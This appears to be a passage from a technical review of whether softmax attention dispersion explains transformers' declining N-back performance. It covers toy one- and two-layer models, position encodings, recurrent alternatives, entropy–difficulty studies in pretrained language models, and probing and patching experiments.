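Sharpening attention with a softmax temperature of 0.67 was a milder change. It lowered d′ from 2.70 to 2.20 in 1-back and also lowered it for every other N up to 5. In 6-back, it raised d′ by at most 0.06.

These edits show that the trained models depend on their off-target weight, which is strong evidence that it isn't simply leakage. They don't show that a model trained with sharper attention from the start would do worse, because the value vectors and the final layer had adapted to the original attention weights, and almost any large change to those weights might have lowered performance.

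### Does a larger N blur the target's position?

The precision account can take a more specific form, in which the head finds it harder to separate the target from its neighbours as N grows. When the same letter stands at the target and at a lure position, the content terms are equal and only the position terms separate the two. Gong calls their difference the position margin:

δ = p(N) − p(N ± 1)

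A matching letter at distance N gets e^δ times as much attention weight as the same letter one place off, where δ is the margin. If blurred positions caused the decline, the margin should shrink as N grows, and models with larger margins should make fewer false alarms to lures.

Neither prediction held. The margin was 4.5 in 1-back, rose to 6.7 in 5-back and dropped to 3.6 in 6-back. Even at 3.6, the target gets about 37 times as much weight as an identical letter next to it. Across the 300 models, the margin correlated with lure false alarms at −0.03 and with d′ at −0.05.

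The result for false alarms is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. On a lure trial the target holds a different letter, so its logit is lower and the lure can gain weight. Suppose that a matching letter adds 3 to a logit, that the target's position adds 4.5, and that the other terms in row 24 are zero. A matching target gets 99% of the weight. Based on the margin of 4.5 alone, we would expect a lure to get about 1%, but it gets 15% when the target does not match. A larger margin would still reduce the lure's weight, so the predicted direction is the same. But differences between models in the strength of the content term could hide the effect, and these correlations also pool all six values of N.

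### Replacing softmax

Gong also trained ten models for each combination of N and an alternative way of turning logits into attention weights. Sigmoid and top-k attention both raised d′ and flattened its decline with N, so competition among positions does seem to affect a one-layer model.

The improvement may come from the sigmoid head's ability to change its total attention weight, rather than from less dilution. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a softmax head can signal a match only by changing where the weight goes. A sigmoid head could produce a large output when the target matches and almost none when it doesn't, which is a simpler signal for a linear step to use.

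Scalable softmax, which Nakanishi designed to counter dispersion in long contexts, did not flatten the decline. This fits the theory of dispersion, because the method adjusts for the number of visible positions, and that number does not change with N.

### Copying a letter, then comparing it

With two layers and a residual stream, a model can separate finding the target from comparing it. In the 2-back sequence b k t k r t t, the current letter at position 6 is "t", the target at position 4 is "k", and position 3 holds a lure, another "t". The model can proceed as follows:

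1. A head in the first layer attends from position 6 to position 4. It uses distance alone, so the lure gains nothing from being the same letter as the query.
2. The head copies "k" into the residual stream at position 6, which still holds the current letter, "t".
3. The second layer tests whether the two letters stored at position 6 are equal. Its query can carry one of the letters and its key the other, so that their dot product depends on the pair.

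The first step needs the same fixed attention pattern that left a one-layer model with no signal. The copy can also be very precise. If the position code puts the target's logit 8 above those of the other 23 positions, the target gets over 99% of the attention weight, and the model can widen the gap by scaling up the weights in its query and key matrices.

The comparison then takes place at a single position and no longer has to compete with the letters in between. The trained models agree with this account, provided the position code lets a head pick out a given distance:

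| Model | d′ for N = 1 to 6 | Error rate if equal on matches and non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, no residual stream | 2.67 falling to 2.15 | 9% to 14% |
| Two layers, learned position codes | 6.4 to 7.2 | below 0.1% |
| Two layers, sinusoidal codes | 5.4 to 5.8 | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| Two layers, rotary codes | 4.5 to 5.9 | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| Two layers, ALiBi or no position code | 1.3 to 1.8 | 18% to 26% |

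Gong also trained a single two-layer model on all six tasks, with an extra token that specified N. The model reached a d′ of 7.7 to 7.8 at every N. Xiong and colleagues likewise trained a two-layer transformer to solve working-memory tasks perfectly.

Complexity theory gives similar results. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that a one-layer transformer can look up the symbol at a given position in a sequence with a width that grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. To decide whether two strings are equal, a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows in proportion to their length, while a two-layer transformer can do it with logarithmic size.

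*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a similar result for a task that asks which token followed the last occurrence of the current one. Earlier tokens can influence a single layer's output only through a few sums of limited size, which can't preserve an arbitrarily long list. The product of the number of heads, the width and the bits of precision must therefore grow in proportion to the list's length. The theorem supports the general value of a second layer, but it doesn't explain the errors of Gong's one-layer models, because 512 dimensions are enough to meet this requirement for 24 letters.

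### Why the position code matters

Rotary codes, which many language models use, divide each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on their content and the distance between their positions. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the attention weight largest at that distance. They also found heads in Gemma 7B, an open language model, that always attend to the previous token and rely mostly on the fastest rotations to do so.

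The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. If query and key line up perfectly at the target, this pair contributes 54% as much one place away, since cos 1 ≈ 0.54. Six places away, it has turned almost full circle and contributes 96% as much as at the target, so a head that has to pick out one letter among 24 also needs slower pairs.

Without a position code, a head in the first layer gives identical letters the same weight. In the sequence t t t, all three keys are the same, so each gets a third of the weight whatever the head has learned. Barbero and colleagues use repeated tokens in this way to prove that such a head can't reliably attend to the previous token.

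ALiBi distinguishes positions, but its distance penalty makes a head attend most to the latest of several identical letters, and Gong concludes that such a head can't single out a distance greater than 1. The ALiBi models also failed at 1-back, which Gong had not predicted, possibly because a head can also attend to the current position, which ALiBi penalises less than the previous one.

These failures don't mean that every two-layer model needs an explicit position code to find an earlier letter. Vasylenko and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to name the token two positions back, using ten million sequences of 32 to 64 tokens. Their models had eight heads per layer and feed-forward blocks. With ordinary softmax attention, accuracy depended strongly on the code once the sequences got longer:

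| Position code | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 51.4% | 18.5% | 9.7% |
| Rotary | 100% | 100% | 81.4% | 41.1% |
| ALiBi in half the heads, none in the others | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the training length, the models without a positional code learned to attend by relative distance. The causal mask makes this possible because each position can attend to a different number of tokens, and a first layer can use this difference to encode position. On longer sequences, the learned attention pattern spread out unevenly.

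Vasylenko and colleagues may have got different results from Gong because their task requires only copying, whereas N-back also requires a comparison. Gong's two-layer models had no feed-forward blocks. Without a position code, they might have needed the first layer to work out positions and the second to copy the target, leaving no layer to compare the letters. Gong's proof about ALiBi covers only a single head. Several heads with different penalties could mix recent letters in different proportions, and a feed-forward block could then recover the letter two positions back. Differences in training or in the number of heads could also explain the different results.

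### Networks that don't use softmax attention

Gong trained four other architectures on the same sequences. All four compress the past into a state of fixed size and can't look back at earlier letters:

- An LSTM (long short-term memory network) uses learned gates to decide what to store and what to erase. With a state of 512 numbers, its d′ was at least 7.9 at every N, and with 32 numbers it fell from 8.2 to 1.8.
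- An LRU (linear recurrent unit) updates its state with a fixed linear rule. It matched the LSTM at the larger size and barely declined at the smaller one.
- Linear attention drops the softmax, which lets it summarise all earlier keys and values in a running sum. It declined with N at both sizes.
- A selective state-space model updates its state with gates that depend on the current input. With a state of 512, its d′ fell from 8.2 to 2.9.

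The selective model's d′ declined far more steeply with N than that of one-layer softmax attention, though its lowest d′ was still above the attention model's highest. A decline with N is therefore not enough to conclude that softmax has spread attention too widely. The LSTM has no attention weights, so attention entropy isn't defined for it.

Gong observes that the decline appears in architectures that weight retrieved information by its content. The small LSTM fits this pattern less neatly, and its recovery at the larger size suggests that its problem was limited storage.

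Research on a different memory task suggests that interference can build up gradually in a fixed-size state. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tested how many pairs of tokens linear attention could store and retrieve. With a state of 1,024 numbers, the model retrieved up to about 32 pairs, and accuracy declined smoothly as more were added. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the size of the state. If Gong's state sizes count numbers in the same way, a state of 512 would hold about 16 pairs, well above the six letters that 6-back requires. Limited storage alone would then not explain the n-back decline, but keeping a moving list of letters in order is a different task from storing pairs.

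The ranking of architectures can also change from task to task. In *Direct access attention* (2026), a selective state-space model recalled 32 stored pairs almost perfectly but dropped to chance at 64, where linear attention with the same state size still made no errors. Softmax attention solved every size tested, up to 512 pairs, because it stores each pair separately.

### What remains of the precision account

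The precision account partly holds for models with one attention layer. These models must compare letters through their attention weights, where all visible positions compete, and the gains from sigmoid and top-k attention suggest that this competition reduces performance somewhat. The evidence doesn't support the claims that a larger N makes the target harder to distinguish from its neighbours or that all weight away from the target is wasted.

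Gong and Zhang's suggestion that transformers have an inherent working-memory limit is less well supported, because adding a second layer removed the decline in 24-letter sequences even though the model still used softmax. Pretrained language models become less accurate as N increases despite having many layers, so their errors need a different explanation, which Gong examined in separate experiments.

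Why one-layer models get worse as N increases is still only partly understood. Gong attributes the decline to how attention responds to content. That response correlates with performance, but the alphabet and the number of visible letters are the same at every N, so it is still unclear why distance should affect it. The switch from attending towards matching letters to attending away from them may be a clue, since it shows that training produces different solutions for small and large N.

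Gong does not report total entropy for any of these models. The experiments therefore test Gong and Zhang's explanation for their 2024 result, but do not show whether total entropy still rises with N after the longer training. Even if it does, the rise could not simply be interpreted as lost precision, because most of the 6-back models signal a match by moving attention weight away from the target.

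## Entropy and problem difficulty measured in pretrained language models

Pretrained language models have hundreds of attention heads and many layers, so they don't have to compare items through the attention weights of a single layer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that their average attention entropy still tends to rise on harder problems. The studies define difficulty in different ways, and most compare different texts. Harder texts usually also differ from easier ones in length, subject and wording, each of which can change attention entropy.

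### Problems that fewer models can solve

Usama and Chang took 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematics word problems), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing a text's sensible continuation). They measured a problem's difficulty by counting how many of 14 models answered it correctly. For six models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters, they computed the entropy of each head's attention over the input and averaged it over all heads and layers. They correlated this average with the number of models that answered correctly, using a subset of 200 problems for each of the six models.

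The correlations ranged from −0.41 to −0.48. They are negative because Usama and Chang counted the models that solved each problem, so harder problems had lower counts. Attention tended to be more diffuse on harder problems, and entropy accounted for 17% to 23% of the variance in the count.

The count is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Qwen-2.5-1.5B answered 55.0% of the problems correctly, more than the 7-billion-parameter (49.4%) and 14-billion-parameter (51.0%) models from the same family. Some failures may reflect the format of the answer more than the difficulty of the problem.

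Usama and Chang measured entropy to explain why the models' internal representations were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones, with a similarity of 0.897 against 0.830 on a scale from 0 to 1. They propose that hard problems spread attention so widely that every model ends up computing much the same average. On GSM8K the pattern was reversed, with a similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They give only one correlation between difficulty and entropy per model, with no separate figure for GSM8K, so it is unclear whether harder mathematics problems spread attention at all.

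They describe the entropy analysis as "correlational, not causal". The robustness checks in their appendix vary the number of problems, the prompt format and the similarity measure. None adjusts entropy for prompt length, benchmark or tokenisation.

### Arithmetic at four levels

In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an analogy with cognitive load theory, a psychological theory about how a task's demands can overload working memory. They sorted arithmetic problems in advance into four difficulty levels, from simple to multi-step, and measured attention entropy in one model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, averaging over heads and layers. They kept to one subject and one question format because attention entropy is sensitive to a text's structure and content.

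| Level | Entropy without reasoning | Entropy with reasoning steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.442 | 4.439 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 4.796 | 4.726 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 5.043 | 4.937 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 6.101 | 5.920 | 0.181 |

Entropy rose with every level, and almost two thirds of the rise came between levels 3 and 4. Each figure is a single average without a measure of spread, so it is unclear how much the levels overlap.

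Adding reasoning steps lowered entropy slightly at every level, by 3% at most. Shang and colleagues point out that the steps also made the text longer, which would normally raise entropy. They conclude that reasoning lets the model work with fewer pieces of information at a time. The drop could also come from the kinds of tokens being averaged. Li and colleagues tracked attention entropy token by token in one response and found that it was high while the model set up the problem and lower during routine calculation. If the average includes the reasoning text, many routine tokens could lower it even if the model's attention when it gives the answer stays the same.

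### Longer chains of steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* measures difficulty as the smallest number of moves that solves a problem. Its main task is a puzzle in which a model rearranges a list by swapping neighbouring items. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. In five open-weight models, the correlation between attention entropy and accuracy was between −0.68 and −0.74. Entropy also rose by 0.023 to 0.031 bits per reasoning step, depending on the model.

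The paper builds on Gong and Zhang's N-back result and proposes that a model's error rate per step grows as its reasoning gets longer, because its attention becomes more diffuse. It acknowledges that entropy and accuracy both depend on the number of steps, which could produce much of the correlation between them. If entropy correlated with the number of steps at 0.85 and accuracy did at −0.85, entropy and accuracy would correlate at −0.72 without any other connection.

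Entropy also plays a small role in the paper's own calculation. For the theory to match the observed decline in accuracy, the combined relative change in entropy and in attention on the tokens that hold the puzzle's current state must be about 5% per step. Entropy started at about 4.2 bits and grew by 0.023 bits per step, or 0.55%, which is about 11% of the required change. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention on those tokens, which the paper did not measure. The precision account also concerns this loss.

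### Right and wrong answers

A correlation between entropy and difficulty has two opposite interpretations. Shang and colleagues take high entropy to mean that the model is considering more of the information a hard problem requires, in which case diffuse attention might help the model solve it. Usama and Chang take high entropy to mean that attention has lost its focus. If they are right, diffuse attention should accompany wrong answers.

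*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* tests whether attention spread predicts wrong answers. For each row of attention weights, it computes 1 − Σ p(j)², which is zero when one position has all the weight and approaches 1 as the weight spreads. It averages this over heads and tokens for five models and five datasets. It reports an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has less diffuse attention than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

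The average was 0.74, which favours the second interpretation, but the values varied widely between models. The three Qwen3 models reached 0.80 to 0.82 and Gemma-4-12B reached 0.73, while Llama-3.1-8B was close to chance at 0.54.

Response length may contribute to this result. The measure hardly changes with length when attention is diffuse, since uniform attention gives 0.990 over 100 positions and 0.999 over 1,000. But the study limited generated text to 768 tokens and removed truncated answers only from its classifiers' training data. A response cut off before its answer counts as wrong and is among the longest. The Qwen3 models wrote an average of 368 to 519 tokens of reasoning on MedMCQA, a medical test, where the AUROC across all models was 0.81. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, they wrote 197 to 310, and the AUROC was 0.69. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model that did not write out its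 reasoning first, had the weakest result. Comparing these results with predictions based on response length alone would show how much entropy adds.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, measured attention entropy in a lower, a middle and an upper layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it responded to science questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Average entropy often failed to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. The variation in entropy within a response distinguished them better. It was greater in incorrect responses, significantly so in the lower and upper layers for all three kinds of question. On the science questions, entropy also dropped more clearly towards the end of correct responses.

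Wang and colleagues sampled 101 evenly spaced tokens from each response, so long and short responses had the same number of measurements. Raw entropy can still change more over a long response because more positions become visible. If wrong answers tended to be longer, the added length could produce some of the extra variation.

The same study measured entropy at the last token of the question in 24 benchmarks. Entropy showed a less clear pattern across benchmarks than activation sparsity, the share of values in a layer's output that are close to zero. This is only weak evidence against a link between entropy and difficulty, because Wang and colleagues ordered the benchmarks by sparsity and grouped them by whether they call for knowledge or reasoning, not by difficulty.

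### High- and low-entropy tokens in one response

Comparing tokens within a single response keeps the problem and its subject the same. Li and colleagues did this in reinforcement-learning experiments that rewarded Qwen3-8B-Base for correct final answers. Every token in a response normally contributes to the parameter update, but they used only the 20% of tokens with the lowest normalised attention entropy, or only the 20% with the highest.

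The results below are accuracies in percent. The average covers AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and three other benchmarks.

| Tokens used in training | AIME | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 34.4 |
| Random fifth | 8.1 | 33.7 |
| Fifth with the lowest entropy | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| Fifth with the highest entropy, all runs | 4.6 | 22.1 |
| Fifth with the highest entropy, successful runs only | 12.3 | 35.8 |
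| All, with emphasis moving from low to high entropy | 9.8 | 37.2 |

Training on low-entropy tokens was stable but stopped improving early, and it did worse than training on a random fifth of tokens. Training on high-entropy tokens produced large updates in varying directions, and five of eight runs collapsed, for example into very short responses. The other three did well on AIME, but Li and colleagues selected them by their outcome, so these runs show only that high-entropy tokens can carry a useful training signal.

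Training on all tokens while gradually shifting the emphasis from low-entropy to high-entropy tokens gave a better average than ordinary training. This held for entropy measured at layer 8, 20 or 31, with averages of 37.2% to 37.4%. With layer 20, the reverse order gave nearly the same average, 36.9%, but only 3.8% on AIME.

Li and colleagues also selected tokens by their position in the response, by the model's uncertainty about the next token, and by their contribution to the training loss. None of these selections reproduced the difference between low- and high-entropy tokens.

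The result holds only partly under the alternative entropy definitions. The difference in concentration between the two groups appears under all of them and persists throughout training, but the training comparisons in the table use only normalised entropy.

Li and colleagues warn against treating high-entropy tokens as simply "hard". Many of these tokens were mathematical notation, such as "frac", "sqrt" and "theta", or operation words, such as "divide" and "minus". Words such as "need", "equation" and "because" tended to have low entropy. A problem with a lot of notation could therefore have a high average entropy without being harder than one written in plain words.

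### Prompt length

Harder problems often take more words to state, and Usama and Chang's measure is not normalised for length. Tripling a problem's length therefore raises the measured entropy by 1.10 nats for a head that spreads its attention evenly.

Differences between benchmarks can be much larger. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, TriviaQA questions averaged about 26 tokens, while HotpotQA questions, which come with passages to read, averaged about 1,240. A head that attends evenly to all tokens would have almost 3.9 nats more entropy at the HotpotQA length than at the TriviaQA length.

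Shang and colleagues controlled for length, but they describe the control inconsistently. In one place they say they matched input length across the four levels, and in another they say they matched it within each level. Only matching across levels would rule out length as an explanation for the rise in entropy. Entropy rose by 1.66 from level 1 to level 4. In nats, the entropy of evenly spread attention would rise by the same amount if the text became 5.3 times as long.

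The entropy values also imply a minimum input length, because a row with n visible positions can't have an entropy above ln n. An average of 6.10 nats requires at least 447 visible positions. If Shang and colleagues matched length across levels, even the simplest arithmetic problems would have had about that many tokens, which seems like a lot. However, they don't name the base of the logarithm, and if the values are in bits, 69 positions would be enough.

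The analysis in *The Deterministic Horizon* has a similar problem because each reasoning step adds text that later steps can attend to. The paper notes that some entropy growth follows from this by definition, but argues that the measured growth is larger than expected beyond about 50 positions. This comparison works if a step adds only one position. If a step takes 20 tokens, the entropy of a head that attends evenly grows by more than 0.023 bits per step until about 1,250 tokens are visible.

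Normalised entropy also depends on length, so it is better to estimate the effect of length from the data. Wang and colleagues did this for activation sparsity by regressing it on the logarithm of prompt length within each benchmark, then predicting the sparsity at a common length. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the original and adjusted values. Nobody has reported this adjustment for the correlation between attention entropy and difficulty in Usama and Chang's data.

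### Subject matter and wording

Pooling benchmarks can create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose an average of 9 out of 14 models solve a problem from benchmark A, and 5 out of 14 solve one from benchmark B. The average entropy is 2.0 nats for A and 2.4 nats for B, perhaps because B contains more formulas. Within each benchmark, the number of models that solve a problem is unrelated to entropy, and the standard deviations are 3 models and 0.3 nats. With equal numbers of problems from A and B, the pooled correlation is −0.31, about 70% of the size of the average correlation that Usama and Chang found (−0.43).

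Agreement between their six models does not rule out such an effect. The models differ in design, but a problem's length and the number of formulas in it could affect all six in the same way.

The last token of a prompt can affect internal measurements. Wang and colleagues added a line with "Answer:" to the end of every question, so that all prompts ended with the same token. The differences in activation sparsity between benchmarks shrank, and the benchmarks' new order by sparsity had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the old one. Prompt length had mattered much less. This control concerned sparsity, but attention entropy at the last token could be just as sensitive, because that token supplies the query.

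### Tokenisation

Numbers raise the same problem as N-back items that span several tokens. If each digit is a separate token and a head attends evenly to all the digits of a number, its entropy is zero for a one-digit number and ln 5 = 1.61 nats for a five-digit number. This difference is almost as large as the rise that Shang and colleagues measured between levels 1 and 4. Harder arithmetic often involves larger numbers, so matching prompts by token count does not remove this effect if the harder problem has longer numbers and fewer words.

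### A few heads or all of them

The same rise in average entropy can come from small changes in many heads or large changes in a few. Between the first two arithmetic levels, the average rose by 0.35. Attention may have become slightly more diffuse in every head, or entropy may have risen by 3.5 in a tenth of the heads and stayed the same in the rest. Only the first would suggest a general loss of focus. In the second case, the heads that changed might not be the ones that find the relevant information.

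*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* gives evidence that averaging over heads hides differences between them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was almost useless for predicting errors, but a classifier given a separate value for each of the model's 1,024 heads reached an AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA. The informative heads may have been too few to affect the average, or some may have become more diffuse on wrong answers and others on correct ones.

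Which heads are informative also depends on the dataset. Across models and datasets, such classifiers averaged 0.87 on the dataset they were trained on. On other datasets they did about as well as the plain average over heads, at 0.74. The middle layers carried the most information, so averaging over all layers probably also weakens the signal.

### A design that would isolate difficulty

The puzzles in *The Deterministic Horizon* come close to a controlled comparison. For a list of a given size, the prompt can have the same length whether the solution takes 5 moves or 25. Measuring entropy at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, would remove the effect of a growing reasoning text. The comparison would also have to keep list size fixed. The paper uses lists of 8, 12 and 16 items, and swapping neighbours can sort any list of 8 items in at most 28 moves, so puzzles that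 need more than 28 moves always have longer lists.

A question about linked values could control the text even more tightly. A prompt might contain these statements, along with several others of the same kind:

k = 3; m = k + 4; p = m − 2. The value of p is

Finding p requires three statements, finding m requires two and finding k requires one. Changing one letter in the question therefore changes the difficulty but not the length, subject, numbers or last token. The causal mask makes attention identical in all rows before that letter, so any difference in entropy must come from the last few rows. Shuffling the statements and reassigning the letters from prompt to prompt would keep distance and particular letters from predicting difficulty.

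Researchers would first have to check that the model makes more errors when it needs more statements. They could then compute entropy separately for each head, using half of the prompts to choose which heads to study and the other half to test them. Comparing right and wrong answers at the same level of difficulty would separate the effect of difficulty from that of failure.

They would also need to record how much attention goes to the statements that the question requires. Suppose a head attends only to relevant statements, with all its weight on one in an easy question and split equally among three in a hard one. If each statement counts as one position, the head's entropy rises from 0 to 1.10 nats because the hard question requires more statements, although no weight goes to irrelevant ones. Dispersion in the sense of the precision account would reduce the share of attention on the relevant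 statements.

For existing benchmarks, human ratings would measure difficulty independently of which models failed. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) compares such ratings of mathematics problems with token counts, the model's uncertainty about the next token and the output of a probe, a small classifier or regression that estimates difficulty from the model's internal state. It also calculates the correlation between next-token uncertainty and the ratings after controlling for the probe's output. A similar analysis of attention entropy could control for prompt length, benchmark and the share of digits and symbols.

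Measuring untrained models would be another check that takes little compute. Usama and Chang already used randomly initialised models as a baseline for their similarity measure. Such models can't solve the problems, so any correlation between their attention entropy and difficulty would have to come from the text itself, for example its length or repeated tokens. If untrained models also produced a correlation of about −0.4, the result for trained models would be weak evidence about how they deal with difficulty.

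## Pretrained models on N-back: where attention lands and which interventions help

Pretrained language models get worse at N-back as N grows, even though two layers were enough to remove this decline in small transformers and pretrained models have more. If dispersed attention causes the decline, attention should miss the target when a model makes an error, and sharpening attention should improve performance. Both predictions assume that the model is attempting the N-back task.

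### Drifting to an easier task

Hu and Lewis tested eight models on the letter sequences that Gong and colleagues had used for ChatGPT. At each step, the model had to name the letter N steps back and then compare it with the current one. All eight models were almost perfect on 1-back. On 2-back, four named the right letter at most 15% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemma 2 27B reached 51% and 57%.

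Gemma's answers changed during the sequence in a way that its average doesn't show. At first most of them fitted 2-back, but from about the middle more of them fitted 1-back. Errors seem to have led to more errors. When Hu and Lewis replaced the model's earlier answers with correct 1-back answers, its later answers moved towards 1-back, and the effect grew with the number of replaced answers. A history of correct 2-back answers influenced the model much less.

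A model that has drifted from 2-back to 1-back may attend very precisely to the letter one step back. Its attention then has low entropy but puts almost no weight on the 2-back target, because the model is doing the wrong task rather than attending imprecisely.

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct kept to the right task for longer. Its accuracy was still 57% in 10-back. This figure is consistent with an average over all 24 letters in a sequence, including the first ten, for which the right answer is "none". If Llama got those ten right, it named the right letter at about 26% of the remaining positions, compared with 5% for guessing among 20 possible letters. Adding practice sequences for every level from 1-back to 10-back raised the 10-back accuracy from 57% to 72%.

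### Correct answers with little weight on the target

Hu and Lewis expected better models to attend more to the letter they had to retrieve. For each head and each 2-back sequence, they averaged the weight that the retrieved letters gave to their correct source. Here are the highest averages they found in any head and any sequence:

| Model | Right letter on 2-back | Highest average weight on the target |
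|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 9% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 2 72B Instruct | 81% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99% | 8.5% |

The two Qwen models fit the expectation, but the comparison between families does not. Llama 70B was the most accurate model, yet none of its heads gave the target more than 8.5% of the weight on average. The best head of Qwen 1.5 14B, which nearly always named the wrong letter, gave the target more than four times as much. Hu and Lewis write that this difference puzzles them.

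One possible explanation is that each letter appears twice in the conversation, first in the user's message and again in the model's reply, so a head can copy it from either place. Several heads can also each contribute a little, or an earlier layer may have moved the letter to another position. The attention weight on one source token measures only one of these routes.

Hu and Lewis describe Llama's attention as "much more diffuse", but they did not measure entropy. Llama's low weight on the target is consistent with either diffuse or concentrated attention, because the rest of the weight could be anywhere. Suppose a head sees 1,000 positions and gives the target 8.5%. If the other 91.5% goes to the first token, as it might in a head with an attention sink, the entropy is 0.29 nats, or 1.3 effective positions. If the head spreads it evenly over the other 999 positions, the entropy is 6.61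 nats, or about 740 effective positions.

### Entangled representations

Xiong and colleagues reported entangled representations in April 2026. In their account, pretrained models do not copy the relevant item directly from the context, so its content is mixed with that of other items. This mixing could cause false alarms to lures even when a head attends to the target.

In the 2-back sequence b k t k r t t, the sixth letter is "t", its target is "k", and another "t" three steps back is a lure. Suppose a later layer detects a match by measuring how much "t" the model has retrieved from earlier letters. A clean copy of the target contains no "t". If the retrieved representation also contains 40% of each letter next to the target, it contains 0.4 units of "t". With a "t" on both sides of the target, it would contain 0.8 units, close to the 1 unit that a true match supplies.

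Xiong and colleagues found that performance fell with memory load and that errors favoured recent items. They also found that suppressing information about the letters improved performance, which is causal evidence that this information impairs it. The bias towards recent items is weaker evidence because, as Gong points out, the precision account also predicts confusions with the target's neighbours.

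### A test with fifteen models

Gong's 2026 study compared the two accounts in pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters: seven sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2 and four of Qwen2.5.

Each prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence. Every line held a letter and its answer, "m" for a match or "-" for no match. The earlier answers in the test sequence were always correct, so a model's mistakes could not lead to later ones, as they did with Gemma. Gong measured how much more likely "m" was than "-" in each model's output, chose a decision threshold on 200 sequences and applied it to 1,000 others.

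| N | Median d′ of the 15 models | d′ of Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 4.28 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.15 |

In 2-back, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures at N−1 or N+1, but to only 4% of other non-matches. Drift to another task explains little of this. Gong found that the distance that best fitted a model's answers differed from N in 14 of the 90 combinations of model and N, all in small models with N of 4 or more.

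### Attention on missed matches

Gong used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another, to find the important heads. The two runs used sequences that differed only in the target letter, so the correct answer was "match" in one and "no match" in the other. A head was important if copying its output alone moved the second run's answer most of the way towards the first run's. One head usually had a much larger effect than the others, and it was the same head at every N. In 2-back it accounted for between 16% and 73% of the difference between the runs, depending on the model.

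Gong then looked at the five most important heads on misses, meaning true matches that a model reported as non-matches. The heads counted as locating the target if they gave its line at least as much attention as each neighbouring line. A classifier trained on correct trials also estimated which answer the heads' output supported. The table gives medians over 14 models for N = 2 and 3 and over 12 for N = 4. Because the values are medians, the rows do not all add up to 100%.

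| N | Attention elsewhere | On target, but the heads' output supports the wrong answer | On target, but later layers lose the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| 3 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 8% | 57% | 27% |

The heads located the target on most misses, almost as often as on correctly answered matches (88% to 91%), so attention landing in the wrong place does not seem to explain most misses. If it did, the first column should have the largest numbers, and they should grow with N.

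However, the criterion is lenient. A head that gives 34% of its weight to the target's line and 33% to each neighbour counts as having located the target, though two thirds of what it retrieves comes from other letters. Imprecise attention could therefore explain some of the trials in the middle column. It explains the last column less well, because the heads there had already passed the right answer along.

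### Lure false alarms

The result is nearly the opposite for false alarms to lures. In 91% to 96% of them, a neighbouring line received more attention than the target, usually the lure's own line. This appears to be what the precision account predicts.

Gong's explanation is that the heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current letter rather than to a fixed distance back. They therefore attend to the target on a match and to the lure on a lure trial. This fits the finding that the heads located the target on only about 25% of correctly answered non-matches. On this account, attending to the lure is normal, and the error comes later, when the model fails to account for how far back the letter was.

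False alarms are also the more common error. In 2-back, the 14 models for which Gong gives these rates missed a median of about 12% of matches and raised false alarms on about 20% of non-matches. With the usual 8 matches and 16 non-matches per sequence, that is about three false alarms for every miss. Most of the false alarms are responses to lures. The finding that attention is usually on target when a model errs therefore applies to only a minority of the errors.

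### Information that the answer does not use

The models can fail to use distance only if they encode it. Gong trained a linear probe to tell matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter. Both kinds of trial repeat an earlier letter, so the probe has to detect how far back that letter appeared. The measure is again AUROC.

| | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the model's own preference for "m" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
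| AUROC of the probe at the best depth | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Lure false alarms that the probe recognised as lures | 95% | 86% |

The models' answers hardly distinguish matches from lures, but a probe of their activations does so almost perfectly, even on trials where the model mistook a lure for a match. The probe performed at chance on the input to the first layer, so the information comes from the model's computation. It was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. The probe did worse on the four GPT-2 models in 3-back, where its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.89 and it correctly classified only 53% to 69% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches.

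The probe's success shows that the models can tell neighbouring positions apart. It doesn't show why the answer was wrong, because a probe can find information that the model never uses for the task.

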